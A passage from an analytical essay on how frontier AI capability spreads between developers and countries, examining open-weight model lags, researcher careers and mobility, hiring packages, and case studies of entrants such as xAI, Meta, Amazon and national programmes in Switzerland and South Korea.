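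Tuning to benchmarks is a more serious problem. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. This fits the longer lags on private tests. Adding GPT-4's full seven-month delay to the longest of those lags, ten months, gives about seventeen months. Even this deliberately unfavourable estimate is shorter than most delays in the nuclear cases, though it is long enough for a leader to release several new models.

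A follower may also match a leader's scores by training on the leader's outputs (distillation), without learning how to build such a model independently. A short lag would then depend on continued access to the leader's models.

Measurements of the open-weight frontier also have a selection effect. They use only whichever follower is best at the time, so we learn little from them about how far behind the others are. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, for example, Kimi K3 scored 44, while DeepSeek's best model scored 36. A three-month lag shows that at least one developer can catch up quickly, but it doesn't show that most could.

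### How a constant lag can hide a growing distance

If the leaders start improving faster, a follower can stay the same number of days behind while falling further behind in ability. The gap in ability is roughly the time lag multiplied by the leaders' rate of improvement.

According to Raschka, the best closed models reached 323 points on the Progress Index on 9 June 2026, 337 on 1 September and 368 by 3 December.

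| Period | Rise in the closed frontier | Days | Points per 30 days | Distance for a follower 93 days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June–1 September | 14 | 84 | 5 | About 15 |
| 1 September–3 December | 31 | 93 | 10 | 31 |

On these figures, the leaders' speed doubled in the autumn, so the same 93-day lag left followers twice as far behind in score. The calculation is approximate because 323 and 337 are the scores of Amazon Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the closed models that first reached those levels may have scored somewhat higher. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A lag that left a follower 4 points behind at the earlier speed would leave it 7.6 points behind at the later one.

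Points on an index mean little to most people, but task lengths are easier to interpret. If the length of task that leaders can handle doubles at a steady rate, then

ratio of leader's to follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed model can therefore manage tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. When the closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the open-weight model can manage tasks of about 7 hours. If closed models' task length doubled every 3 months instead, the same lag would give a ratio of about 2.8, and the open-weight model would manage tasks of only a little over 4 hours.

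The conversion from scores to task lengths is uncertain. When Epoch AI launched its index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of task length. By that estimate, the 8-point gap of early 2026 is a threefold difference, well above Mozilla's factor of 1.74, even though both describe a lag of about four months. Mozilla also found that open-weight models' task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models'. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection deserves little weight because it extends two fitted lines into a period when the leaders have just made a large jump.

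How much the distance matters depends on the use. A weaker model may be good enough for a company that wants a routine program but useless to one that wants an AI system to work unsupervised for a whole day. The distance could also lengthen the lag if the leaders use their stronger models to speed up their research.

A follower still has to speed up as much as the leaders did to keep its lag constant. To match Claude Fable 5.2 within about three months of its November release, an open-weight developer would need a model scoring 368 by around February 2027. That is 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro scored, and gaining them in little more than three months would mean improving about twice as fast as the leaders did over the summer.

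## Studies of where AI researchers train, work and move

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, and Moonshot now trails the leaders by about three months. If the ability to build frontier models spreads mainly through people, both companies should employ staff who learned from someone who has helped train one. Researchers have looked for such links by tracing the careers of DeepSeek's authors and counting moves between companies.

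### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, to look up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex records the institutions that authors list on their papers, which gives a rough career history. Their follow-up, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), added two newer papers. The "Key Team" in the table is the 31 people credited on every paper.

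| | 2025 study | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team members only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 with data | 10 of 31 |

Of the 49 authors with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Most of their American institutions were universities, and the only frontier developer was Google, with one author. These researchers may have learned a lot in America, but few could have learned how to train a frontier model there.

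DeepSeek caught up quickly even though, as far as these records show, almost nobody there had done the work at a leading American developer. This fits poorly with the prediction that ability follows people.

DeepSeek's staff had practice of their own. The company's January 2024 paper described a model with 67 billion weights, and by December the company had trained one with 671 billion. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during the later run, whereas the K2 Team did so dozens of times. This is roughly what we would expect from learning by doing, but it took DeepSeek a year or two rather than a decade.

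### How far to trust the career records

OpenAlex sometimes merges different people who share a name. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) compared OpenAlex with publication lists for scholars in China, the United States and Europe, and found many wrongly attributed papers in all three regions. The name "Zhang, Zhiguo" was linked to three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belong to three different people.

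The DeepSeek data seem to contain similar errors. The American institutions listed include a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and the drug company Pfizer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University in China, but he is listed as moving repeatedly between China and the United States.

The Key Team figures are also suspicious. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so if both studies counted the same way, the 31 people in 2026 are the same 31 as in 2025. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10. The team's earlier median citation count is also roughly 700 in the follow-up but 501 in the original study. Changes in the database or method probably explain more of these differences than changes in people's careers.

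Merged records make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, but OpenAlex also makes them look less international by missing people who studied or worked abroad without publishing there. The percentages also include people who don't train models. Of the 197 people credited on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 47 worked only in data annotation or in business and compliance. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The broader finding that DeepSeek relied mainly on people trained in China is more reliable, because 98% of the DeepSeek authors in the first study had been at a Chinese institution at some point.

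Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press assumed. Their median h-index was 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each, compared with 6 for the researchers credited on OpenAI's o1 report. Merged records inflate the h-index too, probably more for Chinese names, because many people share the same spelling in Roman letters. A long publication list is also poor evidence that someone can run a large training job.

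### Learned at home or brought in earlier?

These careers could mean that Chinese engineers built up the knowhow themselves from papers, open models and practice, or that people brought it to China years earlier. A student whose professor had returned from America would still appear in the data as entirely home-trained.

Yang Zhilin is the best example of a returnee. He completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and had interned at Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). He returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023.

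Few of his peers did the same. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at a leading AI conference that year. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. A mass return therefore can't explain how China caught up, but a few returnees may be enough. Besides Yang, the ten included another company founder, two senior figures at large technology companies and five professors, each of whom can teach many students.

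Foreign laboratories in China may have had a similar effect. An opinion piece in the Stanford Review argues that a generation of researchers trained at Microsoft's laboratory in China and then took "the tacit art of doing research" to Chinese companies. This is plausible, but the piece is not a study. The DeepSeek studies would probably miss such training because they sort institutions by country, not by owner.

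But returnees could bring only what was known when they left. When Yang finished his doctorate, nobody had trained a language model on anything like today's scale. He could have learned how to choose experiments and interpret their results, but not how to manage a run on thousands of modern chips. Moonshot had to gain that skill later, by managing such runs or hiring people who had.

China now has many more people who could learn this tacit knowhow. *China AI Atlas*, an online database, counts 164 researchers who finished their doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025. These figures overstate the growth somewhat, because the database includes only people who have published at one of three major conferences since 2020, and some of the older graduates had stopped publishing by then. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees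 from China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019.

Knowhow can then spread within the country. In *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* ("Silicon Valley spends, China crosses industries, and the AI talent war reaches robotics"), Zhong (2026) mentions reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai had recruited groups of specialists from Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Gul writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that dozens of Chinese companies are producing competitive models, whereas in the United States the ability to do so is concentrated in a handful.

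Both readings are probably partly right. Chinese teams gained some of their general research skill from abroad but learned large-scale training mostly at home. A better test would compare Chinese developers that have similar compute but differ in whether their senior engineers had worked at a frontier developer. If the companies with such engineers caught up no faster, contact with the leaders would matter much less than the theory suggests.

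### Moves between the leading developers

The American evidence fits the prediction better. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which maps the people and organisations behind large language models, traces the ideas behind nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI. OpenAI had recruited mainly from Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic. Staff moves therefore connect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies whose models fill the top ten.

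Anthropic has since gained staff from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire found engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. A quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic.

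Anthropic had the top-ranked model by November 2026, as one would expect if the ability to build such models moves with researchers. But a company that is already ahead can attract the best researchers whether or not they are the reason for its lead. DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving partly out of frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public.

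DeepMind's losses are also smaller than they sound. Zeki reports a net loss in language and multimodal models because 19.2% of the people who left specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But if about two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 1.6 of these specialists for each one it lost, so their number grew even though their share of the staff fell. The figures don't measure whether the newcomers were as good as the people who left, but Google still had models in the top ten in December.

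Anthropic's growth is harder to reconcile with the knowhow explanation. Its research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year. At that rate, a team of 100 becomes a team of 252 in a year, so at least 60% of the staff at the end of the year joined during that year. If newcomers needed years to become useful, a company growing this fast should struggle to stay at the frontier. Anthropic has stayed there, so either many recruits already had the necessary experience, or a small core of experienced people is enough, or newcomers learn quickly when they work beside experts. Any of these would make knowhow easier to spread than the nuclear cases suggest.

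*AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers' moves between 16,000 American companies. Companies gained more productivity when they hired from "flat and lean" organisations, which the study attributes to generalists who learn more of the work and so bring more knowledge with them. This is good evidence that recruits' previous employers matter as well as the number of recruits, but most of these companies had never trained a large model.

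### Companies founded by former staff

New companies are a clearer test, because they start with people and little else. Anthropic's founders, who had worked together at OpenAI, started the company in 2021. About two years later, in March 2023, it released Claude, its first public model. In March 2024, about three years after the company started, Claude 3 Opus outscored OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic reported.

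Mistral was faster at first. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in Paris in April 2023, and by September it had released a model with 7 billion weights that outscored a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. They did this in only five months, which suggests that they brought most of what they needed to train a good small model. But by December 2026 Mistral had no model in the top ten. Anthropic had raised far more money and used far more compute, so experienced founders may be enough to enter the field but not to stay at the front.

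Two successful companies are a biased sample, since founders whose models disappointed get less attention. The effect of experience is also hard to separate from that of money, because investors fund experienced people. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. If the company builds an excellent model, both his knowhow and the compute he could buy will have contributed.

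Several groups have left Google together. In August 2026 its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to found Discovery Loop. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June, and two colleagues from the AlphaFold team followed him. These groups' results could help test Hidalgo's view that teams hold knowledge.

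The early history of computer weather forecasting offers a modest parallel. According to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), progress depended on a small number of researchers, and their moves between countries helped determine where the field developed. For example, the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby moved to Sweden, and Japanese graduate students moved to the United States. But these researchers went to places that had computers or could get them, so this history doesn't separate the effect of researchers from the effect of computers either.

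### What the pay offers show

Employers value some AI researchers very highly. *AI Spillover is Different* cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025. Zhong gives a top figure of $300 million over four years, but warns that some published numbers are inflated. Meta's chief technology officer and some of the people involved denied widespread reports of $100 million signing bonuses.

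Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, according to TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) ("Two legends lost in three days"). The deal also brought other staff and a licence to his start-up's technology, so the price covered more than his skill. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later.

These sums make sense even if a recruit's advantage is small. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute. Someone who makes that compute 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year to the developer, which is more than the $75 million a year that the $300 million package would cost. The high pay may therefore reflect the size of the compute budget more than the rarity of the knowledge.

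A high price for a recruit also doesn't show that the knowledge is tacit. A recruit may know which experiments failed at a rival, or which data mix it uses, and could explain this in an afternoon. The new employer might also be paying for exceptional talent, for a famous name that attracts other recruits, or to weaken a competitor.

The timing of the payments is slightly more informative. Spreading them over four years fits buying a skill better than buying a secret, because a skill remains useful for years while a secret is worth most on the employee's first day. But technology companies commonly spread pay this way to discourage staff from leaving, whatever those staff know.

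Developers also protect knowledge that can be written down. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month delay for some sensitive papers on generative AI, which would make little sense if written knowledge were useless to rivals. Zeki's founder told Nolan that more people left DeepMind around the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to scientists. If so, the rules kept some written knowledge from DeepMind's competitors but also led some of its people to join them.

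### Rules on where people can travel and work

Governments and employers try to control these movements, and the likely effects depend on what people carry.

Journalists reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Staying at home protects any secrets the researchers carry. But if the main obstacle is knowhow, the policy also makes catching up harder, because visits are one way to acquire that knowhow, as they were for the builders of the TEA laser. A country that is behind has more to learn from contact than to lose, so a strict travel ban would probably slow China down in the areas where it trails.

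American visa rules have a similar problem. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays for Chinese students from 2018 onwards, which left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees and stay to work. Keeping students out denies them American training but also deprives American companies of future staff. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Forcing out people who have already trained frontier models would be worse for the United States, because they would take their experience with them.

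Non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a set period, could help distinguish knowhow from secrets. Californian courts don't enforce most of them, which makes it easier for staff to move between the leading American developers. Elsewhere, a researcher might have to wait a year. By then many secrets would be out of date, but the researcher would still have roughly half to two-thirds of the knowhow, by Hidalgo's estimate of how quickly unused knowledge fades. If employers paid almost as much for people after such a wait, that would be good evidence that they were buying skill. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research that found limits on mobility affect how much companies learn from outside.

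Trade-secret law roughly separates secrets from knowhow. It doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files when he was about to leave for OpenAI. A successful suit like this can keep files from a competitor, but the engineer can still use what he has learned about training models. If knowhow is the main obstacle to building frontier AI, lawsuits should do little to stop it from spreading, unless the threat of being sued discourages people from changing jobs.

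## Companies and countries that bought compute and tried to enter

xAI, the company that sued its departing engineer, itself began with people from rival developers. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023 with eleven others, most of whom had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. Its record, and those of other well-funded entrants, can help test two of the theory's predictions. Entrants with plenty of compute but no experienced staff should fall short, and successful entrants should come from related industries.

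### xAI

Eight months after its founding, xAI announced its first model, Grok-1. In the company's own tests, it was better than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but worse than GPT-4. xAI then raised $12 billion during 2024 and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis in 122 days. It trained Grok 3 there, using what Musk said was about ten times the compute of Grok 2, and released it in February 2025 as a serious competitor to the best models. In July 2025, 28 months after the founding, Grok 4 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

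A newcomer can therefore reach the top in under two and a half years. xAI's rise fits the knowhow explanation because its founders were experienced, but the company reached the top only after it had an enormous cluster. By then the team also had two years of practice, so the improvement can't all be attributed to compute.

xAI did not stay there. By December 2026 it had no model in the top ten. Some founders had left, including Igor Babuschkin, a veteran of both DeepMind and OpenAI, who went in August 2025. Losing such people could explain the decline, but xAI's rivals were also buying more chips and improving their methods, and nothing public separates these causes.

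### Meta before and after its hiring campaign

Meta had plenty of chips when it trained Llama 4. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2024 that the training cluster had more than 100,000 H100s. Meta also had experience, since its Llama 3.1 405B had come close to the best closed models in July 2024.

Llama 4 disappointed most users in April 2025. Meta had advertised it as ranking second on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, but that ranking came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The released version ranked around thirtieth. Meta also delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

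Departures may have hurt Meta. Business Insider found in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper still worked there. But two of those who left had gone in 2023 to found Mistral, before Meta trained Llama 3.1, so Meta could lose important people and still build a strong model. Poor organisation is at least as plausible an explanation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the results. He had just left the company after disagreements about its direction, so he was not a neutral source.

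In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The division released its first model on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*, just over nine months after it was formed.

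By September Meta was saying that Muse Spark 1.3 had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). In October it released a stronger model, Muse Wonder. But none of its models was in the top ten in December, so either Meta's claim was overstated or the leaders soon pulled ahead again.

The hiring probably helped, because Meta went from an embarrassing release to a plausible claim of parity in seventeen months. But it is hard to tell how much it helped, because Meta also changed its managers and methods, and raised its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025.

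### Amazon's two attempts

Amazon tried twice. The first attempt began in 2023, when its chief executive set up a unit to build large models under Rohit Prasad, who had run the voice assistant Alexa, according to Li Jia's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”* ("With compute limited, Amazon cuts several of its own AI models and goes all in on a flagship"). Amazon then took in the core team of the start-up Adept and gave its co-founder David Luan a research laboratory. Luan had also worked at OpenAI, according to PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon* ("Amazon closes its AGI lab after barely a year and a half"), so the first attempt had at least some experienced people.

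The unit's Nova models, released in December 2024, never reached the frontier. Peter DeSantis, who later took over Amazon's models and chips, admitted this in June 2026 and said he hoped to be "in the conversation about leading models" within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Amazon owns more compute than almost any other company, but its Nova team could still have been short of it. Sherwood News reported that when Amazon launched Nova, it was also building a cluster of "hundreds of thousands" of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) gives Amazon's capital spending forecast for 2026 as $220 billion, but much of what Amazon builds is for customers.

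*Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon closed an 80-person San Francisco site that worked on advanced AI. Prasad and Luan had already left. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also stopped developing most of the Nova line, including its image and video generators, and moved the resources to one new model. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, led the new team. He had joined Amazon in 2024, when it made a deal with his start-up Covariant, and had earlier worked at OpenAI, before it trained large language models.

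The result was Ergo, released on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion at a time, according to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*. The scores below, which Amazon (2026) published from its own runs, show the percentage of tasks each model completed on a single attempt. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench Science are public tests of coding and scientific work. The other two are Amazon's private tests of software engineering and very long tasks.

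| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Private software test | Private long-task test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 75.2 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 67.3 | 2.9 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 42.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |

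Amazon's Ergo scored only one point below Anthropic's best model on DeepSWE, but it completed less than a third as many of the long tasks. Amazon might therefore have looked level with the frontier or very far behind it, depending on which result a reader saw.

The private tests also overstate Ergo's ability somewhat. It beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi won eight of the nine public ones. Amazon kept the data for its private tasks out of training, but its developers still knew better than Moonshot's what kind of work would score well. By Raschka's count, independent measurements put Ergo about six months behind the frontier at release. It scored about 38 on the Intelligence Index (Lambert 2026, *Podcast #21*), when the leader had 65.

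Even so, the result was much better than most people expected. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, said everyone had thought Amazon's model-building was finished after the cuts. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team that built Ergo was only 11 months old. That figure understates how long the work took, because Amazon had been training large models for more than three years.

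Bad organisation seems to best explain why Amazon's first attempt fell short. The company was rich throughout, and it did better after it stopped spreading its engineers and chips over many products. But the reorganisation also gave one team more compute, so a shortage of compute within the company is almost as good an explanation. Ergo's team could also use methods that others had published since Nova.

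Amazon has not published the work histories of the people who trained Ergo, so it is unclear whether knowhow mattered. If most of them had worked on Nova, they brought years of practice, and the cuts removed less knowledge than they seemed to. If most were new, they learned very quickly.

### Experienced founders with less money

Former employees of frontier developers founded two of the other companies in the table. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with several former colleagues. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. Both companies had far less money than Meta.

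Thinking Machines' model beat Meta's Muse Spark Open on all four tests, which gives some support to the view that experienced people matter more than chips. But Reflection's Beam scored no higher than Muse Spark Open on any of them. Judging by the founders' careers alone, outsiders would probably have expected the two start-ups to do about equally well.

Another weakness of the comparison with Meta is that the scores don't show what Meta can build, because Meta did not release its best weights. Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), but it also said the model was weaker than Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

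### National programmes in Switzerland and South Korea

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, started a joint AI initiative in December 2023. With the national supercomputing centre, they released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Mozilla notes that its weights, training data and code are public, so outsiders can check how the consortium built it. The universities' governing board had given their AI institute 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028, not including the supercomputer's cost. Training used up to 4,096 chips, a small fraction of xAI's cluster.

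The larger version of Apertus can be compared unusually directly with a model from an experienced developer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Both have about 70 billion weights and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so each took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The two models scored about the same on general language tests, although few of the Swiss researchers had worked at that scale before. Apertus scored much lower on tests of factual knowledge.

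But Meta's model was 13 months older. If shared methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 a year, as the regression by Mertens and colleagues suggests, a typical developer in September 2025 could have matched Meta's model with about a quarter of the compute. By that rough standard, the Swiss team was four times less efficient than its contemporaries, and the gap was larger on factual knowledge.

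The Apertus team trained on more than a thousand languages and left out material from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it, even if it had already collected it. Both choices served the project's aims but probably lowered the model's scores on English-language tests, so inexperience need not be the reason for those scores. Apertus shows that a new team can complete a large run and get a respectable model. No team could have reached the frontier of 2025 with this much compute, so we can learn little from this case about whether the Swiss could have done so with more.

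In August 2025, South Korea's government chose five teams to build domestic models meant to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. The budget was 530 billion won (about $380 million), less than 0.2% of Amazon's capital spending forecast for 2026. The government provided chips to teams that needed them and planned to eliminate the weakest teams at regular evaluations.

LG AI Research scored highest at the first evaluation, in January 2026. Its K-EXAONE model got 32 on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, when the leader had about 50. The team had built the model within five months of being chosen, but LG had worked on large models since at least 2021, when it announced one with 300 billion weights. Naver, South Korea's largest search company, announced one with 204 billion the same year. Four years of practice had not brought either company to the frontier, which suggests that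 compute and money held them back more than inexperience did. It could also mean that practice on smaller runs teaches less than the tacit-knowhow theory assumes.

The programme led to arguments about what counts as building a model from scratch. Naver had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained weights. Naver defended this as a normal engineering choice, but the government ruled that its model was not independent enough and eliminated Naver. The head of another Korean company accused the start-up Upstage of copying a Z.ai model, because some of the two models' weights were statistically similar. Upstage publicly showed its training records and earlier checkpoints, and its accuser apologised. Those particular weights can be similar even in models trained separately.

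These disputes affect what a good score can show, because a team that starts from another developer's weights benefits from that developer's compute and knowhow without necessarily acquiring either. If it borrows only a published design, it still has to train the model itself. South Korea's rule made its teams practise more of the work, which makes sense if the goal is to build knowhow, but a company that only wanted the best product would have good reason to ignore it.

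### How the entrants compare

The table gives the shortage that best fits each case. Several of these judgements are weak, because more than one input changed at once.

| Entrant | Compute and money | Experience at the start | Time and result | Most likely shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100,000 chips in 2024; $12 billion raised that year | Founders from leading developers | First place after 28 months; outside the top ten in December 2026 | Compute at first; unclear later |
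| Meta, Llama 4 | Over 100,000 chips | Three generations of Llama, but many departures | Disappointing release in April 2025 | Organisation, perhaps people |
| Meta, Muse | About $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Recruits from all three leaders | First model in nine months; outside the top ten in December 2026 | Unclear |
| Amazon, Nova | Very large, but mostly for customers | Alexa staff and Adept's team | Not at the frontier after three years | Organisation or the team's share of compute |
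| Amazon, Ergo | Resources moved to one model | Mostly unknown | About six months behind after 11 months | Unclear |
| Switzerland | Up to 4,096 chips | Academics, few with experience at this scale | Near a 13-month-old model's level after 21 months | Compute |
| South Korea | $380 million for the programme | Several teams with years of practice | 32 points against the leader's 50 or so | Compute |

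Llama 4 and Nova are good evidence that owning a lot of compute is not enough to build a frontier model. This counts against the simplest version of the compute explanation, but it does not show that knowhow was the missing input. Meta and Amazon both employed people who had trained large models, and may have managed them badly. Hymans argues that bad management also held back Iraq's nuclear programme.

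None of these cases properly tests the first prediction, that total beginners with huge clusters would fail, because none combines as much compute as the leaders had with a complete lack of experienced staff. DeepSeek comes closer on staff, but it learned on a series of smaller models first. The prediction could still be right, since nobody seems to have tested it.

### Did the successful entrants come from related industries?

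Internet search, recommendation systems and very large data centres seemed the industries most closely related to frontier AI. Google worked in all three and succeeded. Meta and Amazon also have most of this background, but neither had a model in the top ten in December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started as new companies, so they had no previous industry. Among the American entrants, then, the founders' previous workplaces are a better guide to success than the company's previous business.

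Chinese entrants have more unusual origins. Gul points out that DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, and that the electronics company Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also build models. Within a year of its first release in 2025, Xiaomi's MiMo series accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of June 2026. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but the company had already released a model with 560 billion weights in September 2025.

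These OpenRouter figures show that companies from apparently distant industries, such as Xiaomi and Meituan, can build models many people want to use. Popularity on OpenRouter depends heavily on price, so the figures don't show that either company reached the frontier.

In the theory's defense, these companies' industries may not be so distant from AI. DeepSeek's parent fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 chips for its trading research by 2021, which probably helped a great deal, and Meituan runs large recommendation and delivery-routing systems. But almost any large technology company has something similar, including many that have never built a good model. The prediction has some support if relatedness means that a company's engineers have already done similar work, but little if it refers to the company's main business.

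### Why these cases are a biased sample

We hear about failed entrants mostly when they are famous or have already released something. Llama 4's problems became public because anyone could download it. If a start-up's only large run fails, it may quietly do something else, and nobody will record how many chips it had or whom it employed. Inexperienced teams therefore probably fail more often than the published cases suggest.

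Some companies may also have stayed out because they correctly judged that they would fail. Oracle and CoreWeave own very large clusters, but they rent them out instead of competing with their customers. They may lack the right people, or renting may be more profitable. Amazon both rents out compute and competes with its customers. According to Stan, it was investing $33 billion in Anthropic while building its own models. If a shortage of knowhow keeps cloud companies out, their decision not to compete is evidence for the theory, but a list of models would not show it.

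Entrants tend to get experienced researchers and compute together. Investors gave xAI billions partly because of who had founded it, and experienced researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute. Well-funded teams without experience, which would be the most useful comparison, are therefore very rare. Even a complete list of entrants would not supply that comparison if nobody is willing to fund such a team.

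### What a clean test would need

South Korea's programme shows what a better test might look like, because it gave several teams the same evaluations on the same schedule. But it chose the teams on merit, so they also differed in staff, money and previous models.

A government without enough chips for every qualified applicant could choose among them by lottery. It could then randomly pick half of the winners to get help from a few engineers who had worked on frontier models. All the teams would get the same training compute, public documents and deadline. They would have to start from random weights and could not train on other models' outputs. They would record their staff's careers before starting and publish their failed runs. Comparing the two groups on private tests of their base and finished models would show where the engineers' experience helped.

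The test would need many teams because results vary so much. If teams' efficiency varied as widely as it did among a major developer's models in the study by Mertens and colleagues, an experiment would need about 28 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold advantage from experience at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a tenfold advantage would take about seven in each group. Results should vary less in a controlled test, since all the teams would be trying to build the same kind of model, but a comparison of six or seven companies could still detect only a very large effect.

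Nobody could afford to run this experiment at the frontier. It might be possible at the scale of Apertus, but an experiment that small would not test the skills that only very large runs require. A cheaper alternative is to look for unplanned changes, such as a late chip delivery that leaves an experienced team waiting, or senior staff suddenly leaving a company that keeps its cluster. These cases would be more informative if the company recorded the change before anyone knew how the next model would turn out.

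## What published research and open models let others reproduce

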